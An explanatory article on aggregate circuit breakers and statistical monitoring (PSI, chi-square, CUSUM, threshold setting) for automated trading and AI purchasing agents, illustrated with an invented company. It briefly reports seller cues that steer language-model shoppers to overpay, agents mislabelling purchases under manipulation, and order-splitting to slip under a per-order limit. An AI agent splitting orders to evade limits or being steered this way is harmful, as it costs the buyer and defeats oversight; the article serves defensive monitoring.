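# Circuit breakers on total outcomes in automated trading, payments and purchasing

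## What a circuit breaker on totals catches that a check on each transaction misses

In automated trading, payments and purchasing, a circuit breaker is a rule that halts or slows activity, without waiting for a person, when a measured figure crosses a set limit. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to pause trading when prices move too far too fast. Trading firms use them on their own orders, and so can companies that let AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and acts) buy things for them. An *aggregate circuit breaker* uses a figure calculated over many decisions, such as the total spent, the average price, the share of orders that go wrong or the spread of purchases across suppliers. A *per-transaction check* tests a single order or payment, for instance against a maximum amount.

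Calder Supply, an invented company, buys maintenance and office goods for its clients' buildings. Its purchasing agents place 20,000 orders a day, around the clock. The average order is £50, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of an order from the average) of £40, so Calder spends about £1 million a day. A per-transaction check refuses any order above £500. On a normal day 0.4% of orders, or 80, turn out to be bad because they are for the wrong item, a duplicate, or a quantity nobody wanted.

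Now a software update introduces a fault that makes the agents pay 5% too much. On the average order that is £2.50, or 0.06 of a standard deviation. The fault would push an order over the £500 limit only if the order was already above £476, and Calder hardly ever places one that large. A reviewer looking at an order for £52.50 would find nothing odd. Over a day, the overpayments add up to £50,000.

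The average of a day's orders varies much less than the orders themselves. If order values vary independently of one another, the standard error of the daily average (how far it typically strays by chance) is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of orders. Here that is £40/√20,000, or about £0.28. The fault's shift of £2.50 is about 8.8 standard errors, which chance would practically never produce. Real daily averages also vary for other reasons, such as the day of the week, so Calder would have to measure how much its own average moves in practice. Even if that variation were twice the theoretical figure, the shift would be more than four times as large. A daily total can also reveal a change in the error rate. If the share of bad orders doubled, each bad order would look like the ones Calder already gets every day, but the daily count would rise from 80 to 160,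 and chance usually moves it by only about nine.

Calder could instead compare the price paid on each order with the seller's quote. That would catch this fault where a firm reference price exists, but honest prices also move. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, generated synthetic payment traffic from production figures, and 14.6% of the honest purchases in it cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price. Sellers who overcharged by 15 to 70% were hard to distinguish from these honest purchases. Detectors tuned to flag at most a tenth of clean traffic caught 3% of the overcharging sessions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the clean ones. Catching more would have meant refusing roughly a fifth of legitimate traffic. The 3% is a rough figure because there were only 36 overcharging sessions, but a 5% overcharge would be even harder to detect.

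Making the check on each transaction more accurate does not help when the rule limits a total. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. If it makes three purchases of $90 in one day, it spends $270 and breaks the daily limit. Even a perfectly accurate check on single purchases would pass all three, because each is under $100. Kurady and colleagues propose adding a check that tracks the running total.

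Securities regulators also expect trading firms to check totals. Trading software often splits a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU markets regulator, ESMA, calls limits on child orders alone "not sufficient" and expects firms to check cumulative volume or value as well, partly to stop an algorithm stuck in a loop. In the US, brokers must both block orders that would exceed aggregate credit or capital thresholds and reject orders of erroneous price or size, according to *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), written by staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator. Some firms have fallen short on the aggregate limits. *Market Access Rule*, a list of findings from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, includes firms that relied on several stand-alone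 control systems and never considered them together.

### Why automated errors add up

Suppose Calder's agents mispriced every order by £2.50, with equal chances of going too high or too low. After 20,000 orders the net error would typically be about £354 (£2.50 × √20,000). When every error is in the same direction, the total is £50,000, or 141 times as much. Twenty human buyers come closer to the random case, because some overpay while others get a good price, and their errors partly cancel. Software repeats its mistake on every order that meets the same conditions. SEC staff give this as a reason for controls before orders reach the market, warning that errors in automated processes "can rapidly compound". The best-known case is that of the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

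The shared cause may be a line of code, a stale price feed or, with AI agents, the model itself. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had language models choose between two matched products, one of which carried an extra sentence: "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." At equal prices, GPT-4o picked that product in all 144 trials. Its price had to rise by 12.9% before GPT-4o chose it only half the time. For Claude Sonnet, a rise of 1.8% was enough. A seller who added the sentence and raised the price by 5% could therefore expect to win most of GPT-4o's choices but lose most of Claude Sonnet's. These are older models in an artificial two-way choice, and the exact percentages shift with the wording of the task. Still, a *fleet* (a group of agents doing the same kind of work, often on one model) would tend to overpay together without any individual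 purchase looking like a mistake.

A change of model can change how every agent in a fleet behaves at once. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping agents on a mock store. It found that one update, from the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash to its official release, switched the agents' preference from products in the bottom row of the page to those in the top row, which shifted sales between products. Error rates can jump too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that in simulated supply negotiations the weakest models accepted loss-making contracts 19.2% of the time, against 0.0 to 0.6% for mid-tier and flagship models. Calder's 0.4% is within the range for the mid-tier and flagship models. If its orders followed the same pattern, switching to a weak model would increase its bad orders from 80 a day to nearly 4,000.

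Mixing models from different developers helps less than one might hope, because models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was stronger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, against 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors correlate at r, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. Three models at 0.77 are then equivalent to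 about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people to between 1.9 and 2.5. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), which studies how AI traders reacting alike can crash a market, cites a similar result in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

One popular per-transaction check has a second model review the first one's decisions, but it can miss errors that both models make. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. An average price or a count of returned goods can expose a shared error because it does not depend on how any model assessed an order.

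### The parts of a breaker

An aggregate circuit breaker has six parts. Calder's settings below are deliberately simple.

| Part | What it does | Calder's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Measured figure | The number the breaker computes | Average price paid per order |
| Window | The period or number of transactions it covers | The latest 20,000 orders, updated after each one |
| Baseline | The normal level and variation, for comparison | £50, with a standard error of £0.28 |
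| Threshold | The value at which the breaker acts | £51, about 3.5 standard errors above the baseline |
| Action | What the breaker does to the activity | Blocks all new orders |
| Restart rule | The condition for resuming | A named manager re-enables the agents after finding the cause |

When the fault begins, the window still holds 20,000 good orders. Overpriced orders replace them one by one, and the average reaches £51 when about 40% of the window is faulty, which takes 8,000 orders, or a little under ten hours. During this interval, called the *detection delay*, the fault costs £20,000. The breaker then blocks the next order. Without it, the loss would grow by another £50,000 every day until somebody noticed. The restart rule matters because a halt doesn't fix the fault, so agents that resumed on a timer would go on overpaying.

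European law already requires trading firms to run a small circuit breaker of this kind. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a control that counts how many times a trading strategy has executed. After a pre-set number of repeats, the system disables itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The regulation doesn't require a baseline, so the firm has to choose a sensible number in advance.

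### Caps, rate limits, alerts and kill switches

Several other controls limit automated activity, and people often use their names loosely. Calder's £500 limit is a per-transaction check that the user cannot override, which ESMA calls a *hard block*. A *soft block* is a warning that the user can dismiss. Splitting an order into smaller ones can defeat any limit applied to each order separately, and ESMA says traders should not be able to get round a hard block this way.

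A budget cap limits how much an agent may spend in a period, and payment systems for AI agents increasingly include one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent payments on blockchains, describes authorisation rules that limit single transactions but not cumulative spending. *AESP* (2026), by contrast, sets out eight checks in sequence, from a maximum per transaction to rolling daily, weekly and monthly budgets. *ActWithin* (2026) notes that AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, already specifies cumulative budgets and a maximum number of payments. A cumulative cap would stop the three $90 purchases, but probably not Calder's fault. Calder needs room for busy days, so it might set the cap at £1.2 million, and the fault raises daily spending only to £1.05 million. On a slightly quiet day of 19,050 orders, Calder would overpay on every order and still spend its usual £1 million. The breaker compares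 the average price with Calder's normal average, so a change in the number of orders does not hide the overpayment.

Rate limits restrict how many actions a system may take in a given time. A rate limit would catch an agent stuck in a loop that reorders the same printer paper every second, but it would miss the 5% fault, which doesn't change the number of orders. Some systems slow down before they stop. *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on the cost of running agents, recommends throttling for sustained high use and a hard cutoff for a single runaway session.

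An alert tells a person that something has happened but leaves the activity running. Kurady and colleagues distinguish a monitor, which observes a system without altering what it does, from a gate, which can change its course. In their terms, an alert is a monitor and a circuit breaker is a gate. The European regulation requires trading firms to generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, but a person still has to read the alert and act on it. Calder's fault costs about £2,080 an hour. If an alert goes out at six on a Friday evening and nobody reads it until nine on Monday morning, the fault costs about £131,000 in the meantime.

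A kill switch stops a system and cancels its outstanding orders, usually at a person's command. The regulation requires trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, and to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each one. A kill switch doesn't compare a measurement with a threshold, so somebody has to decide when to use it. A circuit breaker can trigger the same shutdown and cancellations automatically.

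### Where a breaker on totals falls short

A breaker on totals acts only after some harm has occurred, because it works by detecting that harm. Under Calder's settings, £20,000 was lost before the halt. A shorter window would trigger the breaker sooner, but an average over fewer orders varies more, so the risk of a *false halt* (a stop when nothing was wrong) would rise unless the threshold were also set further from the normal average.

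The breaker also does badly against a single catastrophic transaction. If one agent misreads a quantity and places an order for £15,000, the average over 20,000 orders rises by only 75 pence and the breaker does not trip. An order of £100,000 would trip it, but only after the order had gone through. The £500 limit on each order would stop both beforehand. This is why trading rules call for several layers of control. The European Commission states in the same regulation that different types of risk need different controls, some before the order, some in real time and some after the trade.

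A shift in an average also doesn't show what caused it. If Calder's suppliers all raised their prices by 5% in the same week, the average would cross £51 just as it does under the fault, and a person would have to work out which had happened.

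## Choosing which totals, rates and distributions to watch

Calder's breaker monitors the average price paid per order, which is a good way to detect a fault that raises every price. That average would not change if the agents placed twice as many orders at the usual prices, or sent more and more of their orders to one supplier. Other figures would change, and they fall into three types: totals (money spent, orders placed), rates (one figure divided by another, such as the share of orders that turn out bad) and distributions (how orders spread across prices, suppliers or hours of the day).

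### Totals: spend, order counts and exposure

Total spend reveals runaway buying whatever its cause, and the order count reveals an agent stuck in a loop even if each order is tiny. Calder also needs a lower limit on each, because if the agents silently stop ordering, the first sign may be a building that has run out of fuses. In its supervisory statement on algorithmic trading, the PRA (2018), which supervises UK banks, expects controls on at least message rate, order frequency, order and position size, exposure to each counterparty, and stale data. A limit on the age of a price feed can stop agents from buying at yesterday's prices before any bad order reaches the totals.

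Small faults are hard to detect in totals because demand changes the totals too. Suppose Calder's daily spend has a standard deviation of 8%, or £80,000, from changes in demand alone. The fault that adds £50,000 a day is then only about 0.6 standard deviations, too little to stand out on a single day. If the days vary independently, Calder would need to average about 23 of them before the fault stood three standard errors above normal, and by then it would have overpaid £1.15 million. A good demand forecast would help more. If Calder could predict its spend to within 3%, the fault would be about 1.7 standard deviations of the remaining variation, still well short of a clear signal.

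Spend and order counts also don't measure how easily purchases can be undone. *Exposure* is the amount a company could still lose on commitments it has already made. Suppose Calder can normally recover three quarters of an order's cost by cancelling or returning it. A day's £1 million of orders then carries £250,000 of exposure. If the agents shift to goods that sellers will only half refund, exposure doubles to £500,000 while spend, order count and average price stay the same.

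In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that shared an exposure limit of $250,000. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per purchase, with a limit on how often it could buy. When a supplier's price alert prompted them all to buy at once, every purchase passed its own checks, yet the group exceeded the shared limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. A running balance that counted 52% of each purchase's value against the limit, a cautious estimate of what the company could not recover, kept every run within the limit by admitting only 14% of the purchases in the rush. The choice of which total to monitor also mattered. A breaker that waited for observed losses let the group reach 2.2 times the limit when the loss figures arrived late, because the agents had already committed the money. Mohammadi chose the simulation's parameters,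 so these multiples would differ elsewhere.

Orders should therefore count toward a total when they go out, before anyone knows whether they will succeed. The UK's version of the European regulation on trading firms, in the FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), requires a firm to immediately include all orders sent to a trading venue when it calculates its limits.

### Rates and the choice of denominator

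Dividing total spend by the number of orders removes most of the effect of demand, so the 5% fault again stands out at 8.8 standard errors. The average order still depends on what Calder buys. Suppose 75% of its orders are for consumables at an average of £30 and 25% are for equipment at £110, which gives the usual £50. If equipment's share rose to 26.25%, the average would reach £51 and trip the breaker with nobody overpaying. A fall in equipment's share is worse because it can hide the fault. With the fault running, consumables cost £31.50 and equipment £115.50, but if equipment's share fell to 22%, the average would be £49.98. Calder can avoid both problems by calculating the average price in each category and combining them with the normal 75% and 25% weights. The fault then raises the average to £52.50 however orders are split between the two categories. This works only if the categories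 are narrow enough that the goods in each stay much the same.

If Calder divides bad orders by order *attempts*, a fault that makes the agents submit everything twice can hide a rise in errors. With 160 bad orders in 40,000 attempts, the error rate is the normal 0.4%, although the number of bad orders has doubled. Dividing by the 20,000 completed orders gives 0.8%. Error rates also vary widely when the denominator is small. In a quiet period with 100 orders, one bad order makes the rate 1%, compared with the expected 0.4%.

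The share of bad orders doesn't show how much each one costs. If Calder's 80 daily bad orders lose £50 each, the loss averages 20p over all 20,000 orders. If each bad order began to lose £200, the error rate would stay at 0.4% while the average loss per order rose to 80p. If agents placed three times as many orders with the usual share of mistakes and the usual loss on each, total losses would triple but both rates would stay the same, so a breaker that watches rates also needs to watch a total.

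Calder learns that an item was wrong only after it arrives, and payment fraud can take weeks to discover. Refused orders, cancellations and refund requests are earlier but rougher signs of trouble. In trading, the warnings that traders override are a similar early sign. ESMA's 2026 briefing recommends that monitoring staff check for unusual trading after repeated soft-block warnings. A jump in rejections can also come from a supplier's faulty website, so it is a better reason to investigate or slow down than to stop everything.

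### Distributions and how to test them

Suppose Calder buys from 20 suppliers, each of which normally receives 5% of its orders. One supplier's share then rises to 9%, and the other 19 lose share equally, while total spend and average price stay the same. Perhaps the supplier's product descriptions have started to make the agents' model more likely to choose it. Each day, £40,000 of orders that used to go elsewhere goes to this supplier, and Calder depends on it more.

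The simplest test is to count the supplier's orders. Calder expects 1,000 a day and now sees 1,800. If the supplier for each order were chosen independently, the daily count would have a standard deviation of √(20,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 31, so the rise of 800 is about 26 standard deviations. Real orders come in clumps, because a client refitting a building may send many to one supplier. If they came in clumps of ten, the standard deviation would be about 97, and the rise would still be more than eight standard deviations.

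Banks usually use a different measure, the *population stability index* (PSI), to check whether today's loan applicants resemble those on whom they built a credit model. If q is a category's normal share and p its current share, then

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

where the sum runs over all categories. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the customary reading: below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. For Calder, the favoured supplier contributes 0.04 × ln(1.8), or 0.0235, and the other 19 together add 0.0017. The total is about 0.025, a quarter of the lowest alarm level. The supplier's share would have to reach nearly 14% before the index hit 0.1.

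The *chi-square test* compares the same shares by adding up (actual count − expected count)² / expected count over all suppliers. This table compares it with the other measures for one day of 20,000 orders. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss the last three measures, and the alarm levels for the effect size and the largest relative change come from their examples.

| Measure | What it computes | Result | Alarm level | Alarm? |
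|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count test | Change in one supplier's orders, in standard deviations | 26 | 3 | Yes |
| Chi-square | The sum above, over 20 suppliers | 674 | 30.1 | Yes |
| PSI | The index above | 0.025 | 0.1 | No |
| Effect size | Average change in share, scaled by each share's natural variation | 0.018 | 0.1 | No |
| Largest relative change | Biggest change in a share, divided by its normal size | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
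| Overlap | Part of the distribution that has not moved | 0.96 | None set | – |

The results differ because the count and chi-square tests check whether chance could explain the change, while PSI, the effect size and the overlap measure how large it is. A change of supplier on 4% of orders is small relative to the whole distribution. With enough data, a test for chance will flag changes too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose applicants shift from 50% to 50.5% male. At 100,000 records, the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which compares two cumulative distributions, gives a 0.15% probability that chance would produce so large a difference. Calder could avoid such alarms by halting only if the count test rules out chance and the supplier's share has also moved by at least two percentage points. A rise of half a point would then not cause a halt, even though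 it is more than three standard deviations at Calder's volume. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) takes a similar approach for banks, using a version of the chi-square measure that lets the user set how large a shift to tolerate.

Fixed PSI cut-offs also fail in small samples, but there they raise too many alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared 30 daily batches with the data they were drawn from, so every alarm was false. With a cut-off of 0.2, PSI raised alarms on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on 29 days at 100 records, on about 12 at 150 and on almost none at 250 or more. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than half a false alarm over the 30 days at every batch size. A single test at the 5% level would normally give 1.5, so other users should not count on so few.

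The remedy is to adjust the cut-off to the amount of data. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) sets out a correction from earlier work. For a baseline sample of n orders and a current sample of m, PSI × nm / (n + m) follows the chi-square distribution when nothing has changed, so the two measures can share a cut-off. When Calder compares two days of 20,000 orders each, the alarm level of 30.1 for 20 suppliers corresponds to a PSI of 0.003. With only 100 orders on each side, it corresponds to 0.6. The customary 0.1 is therefore about 33 times too high for Calder's daily orders and six times too low for samples of 100. The correction also has to allow for chance variation in the baseline. Ba calculates that, with five categories, treating a baseline sample as exact when it is no larger than the current one raises the false-alarm rate from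 5% to about 31.5%.

PSI also becomes infinite when the agents place a first order with a new supplier, because that supplier's normal share is zero. In a simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, a handful of customers in a previously empty category made the index infinite, although the underlying distribution had not changed. Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite. Calder would also benefit from counting orders to new suppliers separately, since a buyer wants to know about unfamiliar suppliers anyway.

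The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs values with a natural order, so it works for prices but not for suppliers. It measures the largest gap between the normal and current share of orders below any given price. If Calder's order values follow a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the 5% fault opens a gap of about 2.8 percentage points. When a day's orders are compared with a long price history, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about one point only 5% of the time, so the test would detect the fault. PSI would be at most 0.005, which is below the customary cut-off. Tracking the average price is a simpler way to detect this fault. A price distribution is more useful for detecting changes of shape, such as a pile-up of orders between £450 and £500, which suggests that agents are splitting large purchases to stay under Calder's £500 limit.

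The distribution of orders over the day can show that agents are acting together. Calder receives about 833 orders in an average hour. If an alert led the agents to place 3,000 in one hour and correspondingly fewer later, the daily total would look normal. Two proposals for groups of AI agents include similar measures. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests circuit breakers on transaction frequency, volatility and one group's monopoly over resources. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the correlation between agents' actions to trigger pauses or rate limits.

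### Gross and net figures

A net figure subtracts one side of an account from the other, and a gross figure adds them. Suppose a fault makes Calder's agents order £200,000 of duplicate goods a day and then return them for full refunds. Net spend stays at £1 million, but gross purchases rise to £1.2 million and refunds rise by £200,000. Calder pays for the shipping and has cash tied up until the refunds arrive.

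A trading firm that buys £5 million of one share and sells short £5 million of another (sells shares it has borrowed and must later buy back) has a net position of zero and a gross position of £10 million. If the first share falls by 2% and the second rises by 2%, the firm loses £200,000. In 2012, offsetting positions partly hid the scale of Knight Capital's faulty trading from anyone looking at net figures. But gross figures make a firm that deliberately balances one position with another look riskier than it is. A firm that does this routinely needs limits on both its net and gross positions.

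Averages can hide offsetting changes in the same way. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated 10,000 bank customers with two characteristics changing at once. More customers held credit cards elsewhere, which raised their risk of default, and more had made no recent credit enquiries, which lowered it. The average predicted risk barely moved, from 9.92% to 9.69%, although a fifth of customers had changed category on the first characteristic and a tenth on the second. An analyst watching only the average would have missed both changes, but looking at each characteristic separately revealed them.

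### Grouping by agent, supplier and version

Pooling all orders can hide a fault that affects only some of them. Suppose a supplier with 5% of Calder's orders starts charging 20% too much, costing Calder £10,000 a day. The average over all orders rises by only 50p, or 1.8 standard errors, and stays below the breaker's £51 threshold. The average over that supplier's 1,000 orders rises by £10, which is 7.9 times its standard error of £1.26. In general, if a fault affects a fraction f of the orders, and they vary as much as the rest, measuring them separately makes the signal 1/√f times as strong in standard errors, or about 4.5 times for a fraction of 5%.

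Splitting orders into groups makes a fault that all agents share harder to detect. If Calder has 100 agents placing 200 orders each, the original 5% fault shifts any one agent's daily average by only 0.9 standard errors, but it shifts the pooled average by 8.8. Calder therefore needs to watch the pooled average as well as a few groups chosen to match likely causes. Each extra group also adds a chance of a false halt. The FCA's rules call for controls, where appropriate, on individual clients, financial instruments, traders and trading desks, and on the firm as a whole. Under Mohammadi's running balance, each purchase an agent makes must similarly fit within the budgets of the agent, the workflow and the company. Checking by group requires a label on every order for each group, which is one reason to record the software version along with the agent and supplier.

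Outcomes are worth tracking separately for each software version because a company can release an update gradually. If a tenth of Calder's orders initially go through the new version, the 5% fault moves the pooled average by less than one standard error but the new version's average by 2.8 standard errors. Comparing the two versions on the same day also cancels out price changes that affect both.

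*ClinGuard* (2026), a design for supervising AI that coordinates patients' care, monitors differences between subgroups and sets a new baseline whenever the acting model changes. A new baseline is sensible after a deliberate change, but it can also make a fault look normal. If Calder recalculated its baseline from the first day of the faulty update, £52.50 would become the expected price. *ClinGuard* reduces this risk by taking its baseline from "shadow mode", in which the system runs but its decisions have no effect. Detecting gradual change also requires an older baseline. ESMA's briefing warns that small recalibrations of a trading model can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Ten updates that each raised Calder's prices by 0.5% would raise them by 5.1% in total, but comparing each version only with the previous one would show differences of less than one standard error.

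### Taking the data from outside the system

A breaker needs accurate data, and the easiest place to get them is often the system being watched. If Calder's agents log the price a seller quoted while the seller charges 5% more, an average calculated from the logs will stay at £50. If an agent loses its connection after sending an order and sends the order again, the log may show one purchase when the supplier has two. In both cases, the fault that the breaker should detect also makes the log wrong. The bank statement and the suppliers' invoices would show what Calder actually paid.

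European rules require trading firms to make this comparison. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), an official answer about the rule, says firms must check their own reports against those of outside parties such as trading venues and brokers for two main reasons. The first is to find discrepancies early. The second is to calculate the firm's true exposure when it trades through several systems or brokers, so that alerts arrive before it breaches its limits. The people watching should be independent too. Under the UK rules, an algorithm must be monitored both by the trader in charge of it and by a risk function that does not report to the trader.

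An AI agent may also mislabel what it does, by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. In Mohammadi's design, a separate service, not the agent, sets the charge for each purchase. The service works out the type of purchase from the tool and the request, charges anything it cannot identify at the most expensive matching rate, and later checks its estimates against settlement receipts. Mohammadi found that losses could still exceed the limit when the purchase types were wrong, so this service also needs auditing.

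Outside records usually arrive later than internal ones, so Calder could count orders as they pass through a separate payment service that the agents cannot alter, and compare that count with bank records every hour. The gap between the two is also worth watching. If Calder's logs and its bank normally agree to within a few hundred pounds, an unexplained difference of £2,080 an hour would reveal the fault in the quote example within the first hour or two of bank data.

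The table matches the faults in this section to a measure that would reveal each one and a measure that would not.

| Fault | Measure that reveals it | Measure that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| All prices 5% too high | Average price with a fixed item mix | Total spend |
| Agent repeats an order in a loop | Order count for each agent | Average price |
| More orders go wrong | Bad orders per completed order | Total spend |
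| Each bad order costs more | Loss per order | Share of bad orders |
| Purchases become harder to undo | Exposure | Spend and order count |
| One supplier gains share | Count test on supplier shares | PSI with a 0.1 cut-off |
| One supplier overcharges | Average price for each supplier | Average price over all orders |
| Agents all buy at once | Orders for each hour | Daily order count |
| Duplicate orders, later refunded | Gross purchases and refunds | Net spend |
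| Logs show the wrong price | Gap between logs and bank records | Any figure based on the logs |

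## Setting the threshold and the time window

A low threshold stops a fault early but also interrupts normal buying more often. A high one rarely interrupts anything but lets a fault run for longer. For one kind of fault, the yearly cost of a setting is

yearly cost = F × C + r × L × D

Here F is the number of false halts a year, and C is the cost of each, such as late deliveries and staff time. For real faults, r is the number a year, L is the loss per hour while a fault runs, and D is the detection delay in hours. Raising the threshold reduces F and increases D. Calder can work out C and L from its accounts and guess r from past incidents. To find F and D, it has to know how much its figures vary when nothing is wrong.

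### How many false halts to expect

Suppose Calder checks a measure once an hour and halts if it is more than three standard deviations from its baseline in either direction. If the hourly figures are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), each check has a 0.27% chance of causing a false halt. With 8,760 checks a year, Calder should expect about 24 false halts. With a threshold of four standard deviations, it should expect about 0.6. The table shows how these numbers change when extreme values are more common than in the bell curve ("fat tails"), and when Calder watches 50 measures instead of one.

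| Threshold | One measure, normal | One measure, fat tails | 50 measures, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 24 a year | 103 a year | 1,183 a year |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.6 | 31 | 28 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.005 | 12 | 0.25 |

The fat-tailed column uses Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. Raising the threshold from three to four standard deviations removes 98% of the false halts if the data are normal, but only 70% with these fat tails. With 50 normally distributed measures, Calder would need a threshold of about 4.7 standard deviations to keep the total to one false halt a year. The expected total is the sum of the expected false halts for each measure, even if the measures are correlated, but correlated measures tend to trip together and so cause fewer separate interruptions.

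Regular daily patterns also cause false halts. Suppose clients order more equipment between nine and eleven on weekday mornings, which raises the average price by £2 in those hours. The standard error of an hour's average is £1.39, so a limit three standard errors above £50 is £54.16. That is only £2.16 above the normal average for those mornings, so an hour's average would exceed it by chance about 6% of the time, causing about 31 false halts a year. Calder could keep a separate baseline for each of the 168 hours of the week. After a year, though, each baseline would have only 52 readings, and its standard deviation would typically be wrong by about 10%. An estimate that is 10% too low turns a limit of three standard deviations into one of 2.7, which multiplies the false halts by 2.6.

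The hours may not be independent either. If each hour's deviation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, a day's average varies about 1.7 times as much as the simple formula predicts. A limit set at three of that formula's standard errors would then cause a false halt about one day in 13. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends monitoring AI output for changes in how each value depends on earlier ones, because successive outputs are rarely independent.

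The best check is to run the proposed breaker over past records and count how often it would have tripped, but this gives only a rough answer for rare events. If the breaker would not have tripped in one year of normal data, the true rate could still be as high as three false halts a year.

### Fixed limits, control charts and cumulative sums

The simplest breaker has a fixed limit that somebody chooses, such as 15 bad orders in an hour. It is easy to explain, but it doesn't account for how much the count normally varies.

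A *control chart*, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s, uses past data to set the limit. Calder would record the measure over a normal period, calculate its average and standard deviation, set a limit some number of standard deviations from the average, and compare each new hour's figure with that limit. Calder's normal rate of 0.4% gives an average of 3.33 bad orders an hour. Counts of rare, independent events usually follow the *Poisson distribution*, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, or 1.83 in this case. Three standard deviations above 3.33 is 8.8, so Calder would halt at nine. But the Poisson distribution is lopsided when the average is small, and nine or more bad orders would occur by chance in about 64 hours a year. To have fewer than one false halt a year, Calder would need to raise the limit to 13.

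If the bad-order rate doubles to 0.8%, or 6.67 bad orders an hour, the chance of 13 or more in an hour is still only 1.9%, so the chart would take 52 hours on average to detect the fault. It compares each hour with the limit separately, so a long run of slightly bad hours below the limit never triggers a halt. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call this "information loss".

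The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from one hour to the next. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954. It works in four steps:

1. Calder chooses the fault it most wants to detect, here a doubling of the bad-order rate.
2. Each hour, it calculates how much more likely the latest count would be under the doubled rate than under the normal one. For x bad orders, this ratio is 2^x × e^(−3.33), and its natural logarithm is 0.693x − 3.33. The result is the hour's score, which is positive if there were at least five bad orders and negative otherwise.
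3. It adds the score to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, so that months of good performance cannot build up a credit that hides a new fault.
4. It halts when the total reaches a limit.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain how to choose the limit in *Beyond boundaries* (2024), their review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. If Calder wants an average of at least γ hours between false halts, it can set the limit at the natural logarithm of γ. For one false halt a year, γ is 8,760 and the limit is 9.08. The true rate will usually be lower, because γ is a guaranteed minimum. The average delay is roughly

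D ≈ ln γ / I

where I is the average score per hour while the fault runs. For a doubled rate, I is 6.67 × 0.693 − 3.33, or 1.29. The delay is therefore about 7 hours, compared with 52 for the control chart. During that time the fault causes about 23 extra bad orders, which cost about £1,200 at £50 each. The delay counts from when Calder learns which orders were bad, so if goods take two days to arrive, the halt comes two days later.

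Dividing the scores by 0.693 makes the running total easier to follow. Each hour, Calder adds the number of bad orders to the total, subtracts 4.81, and halts if the total reaches 13.1. In this invented example, the fault begins in the second hour.

| Hour | Bad orders | Count minus 4.81 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1.81 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.19 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 9 | 4.19 | 6.57 |
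| 5 | 6 | 1.19 | 7.76 |
| 6 | 4 | −0.81 | 6.95 |
| 7 | 10 | 5.19 | 12.14 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.19 | 13.33: halt |

No single hour comes close to the control chart's limit of 13.

*Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) showed that when false halts must be very rare, no other method has a much shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard at any false-halt rate. Both results assume independent data and a known fault. The delay formula is an approximation. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) shows that the formula's error stays roughly constant as γ grows, so it matters less for longer delays.

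CUSUM also detects the 5% price fault faster than Calder's £51 breaker, which takes 9.6 hours, by which time the fault has cost £20,000. If the data are normally distributed and independent, that breaker would cause about one false halt a year. A CUSUM on hourly prices, limited to the same number of false halts, would detect the fault in about 5.6 hours, and the fault would cost £11,600.

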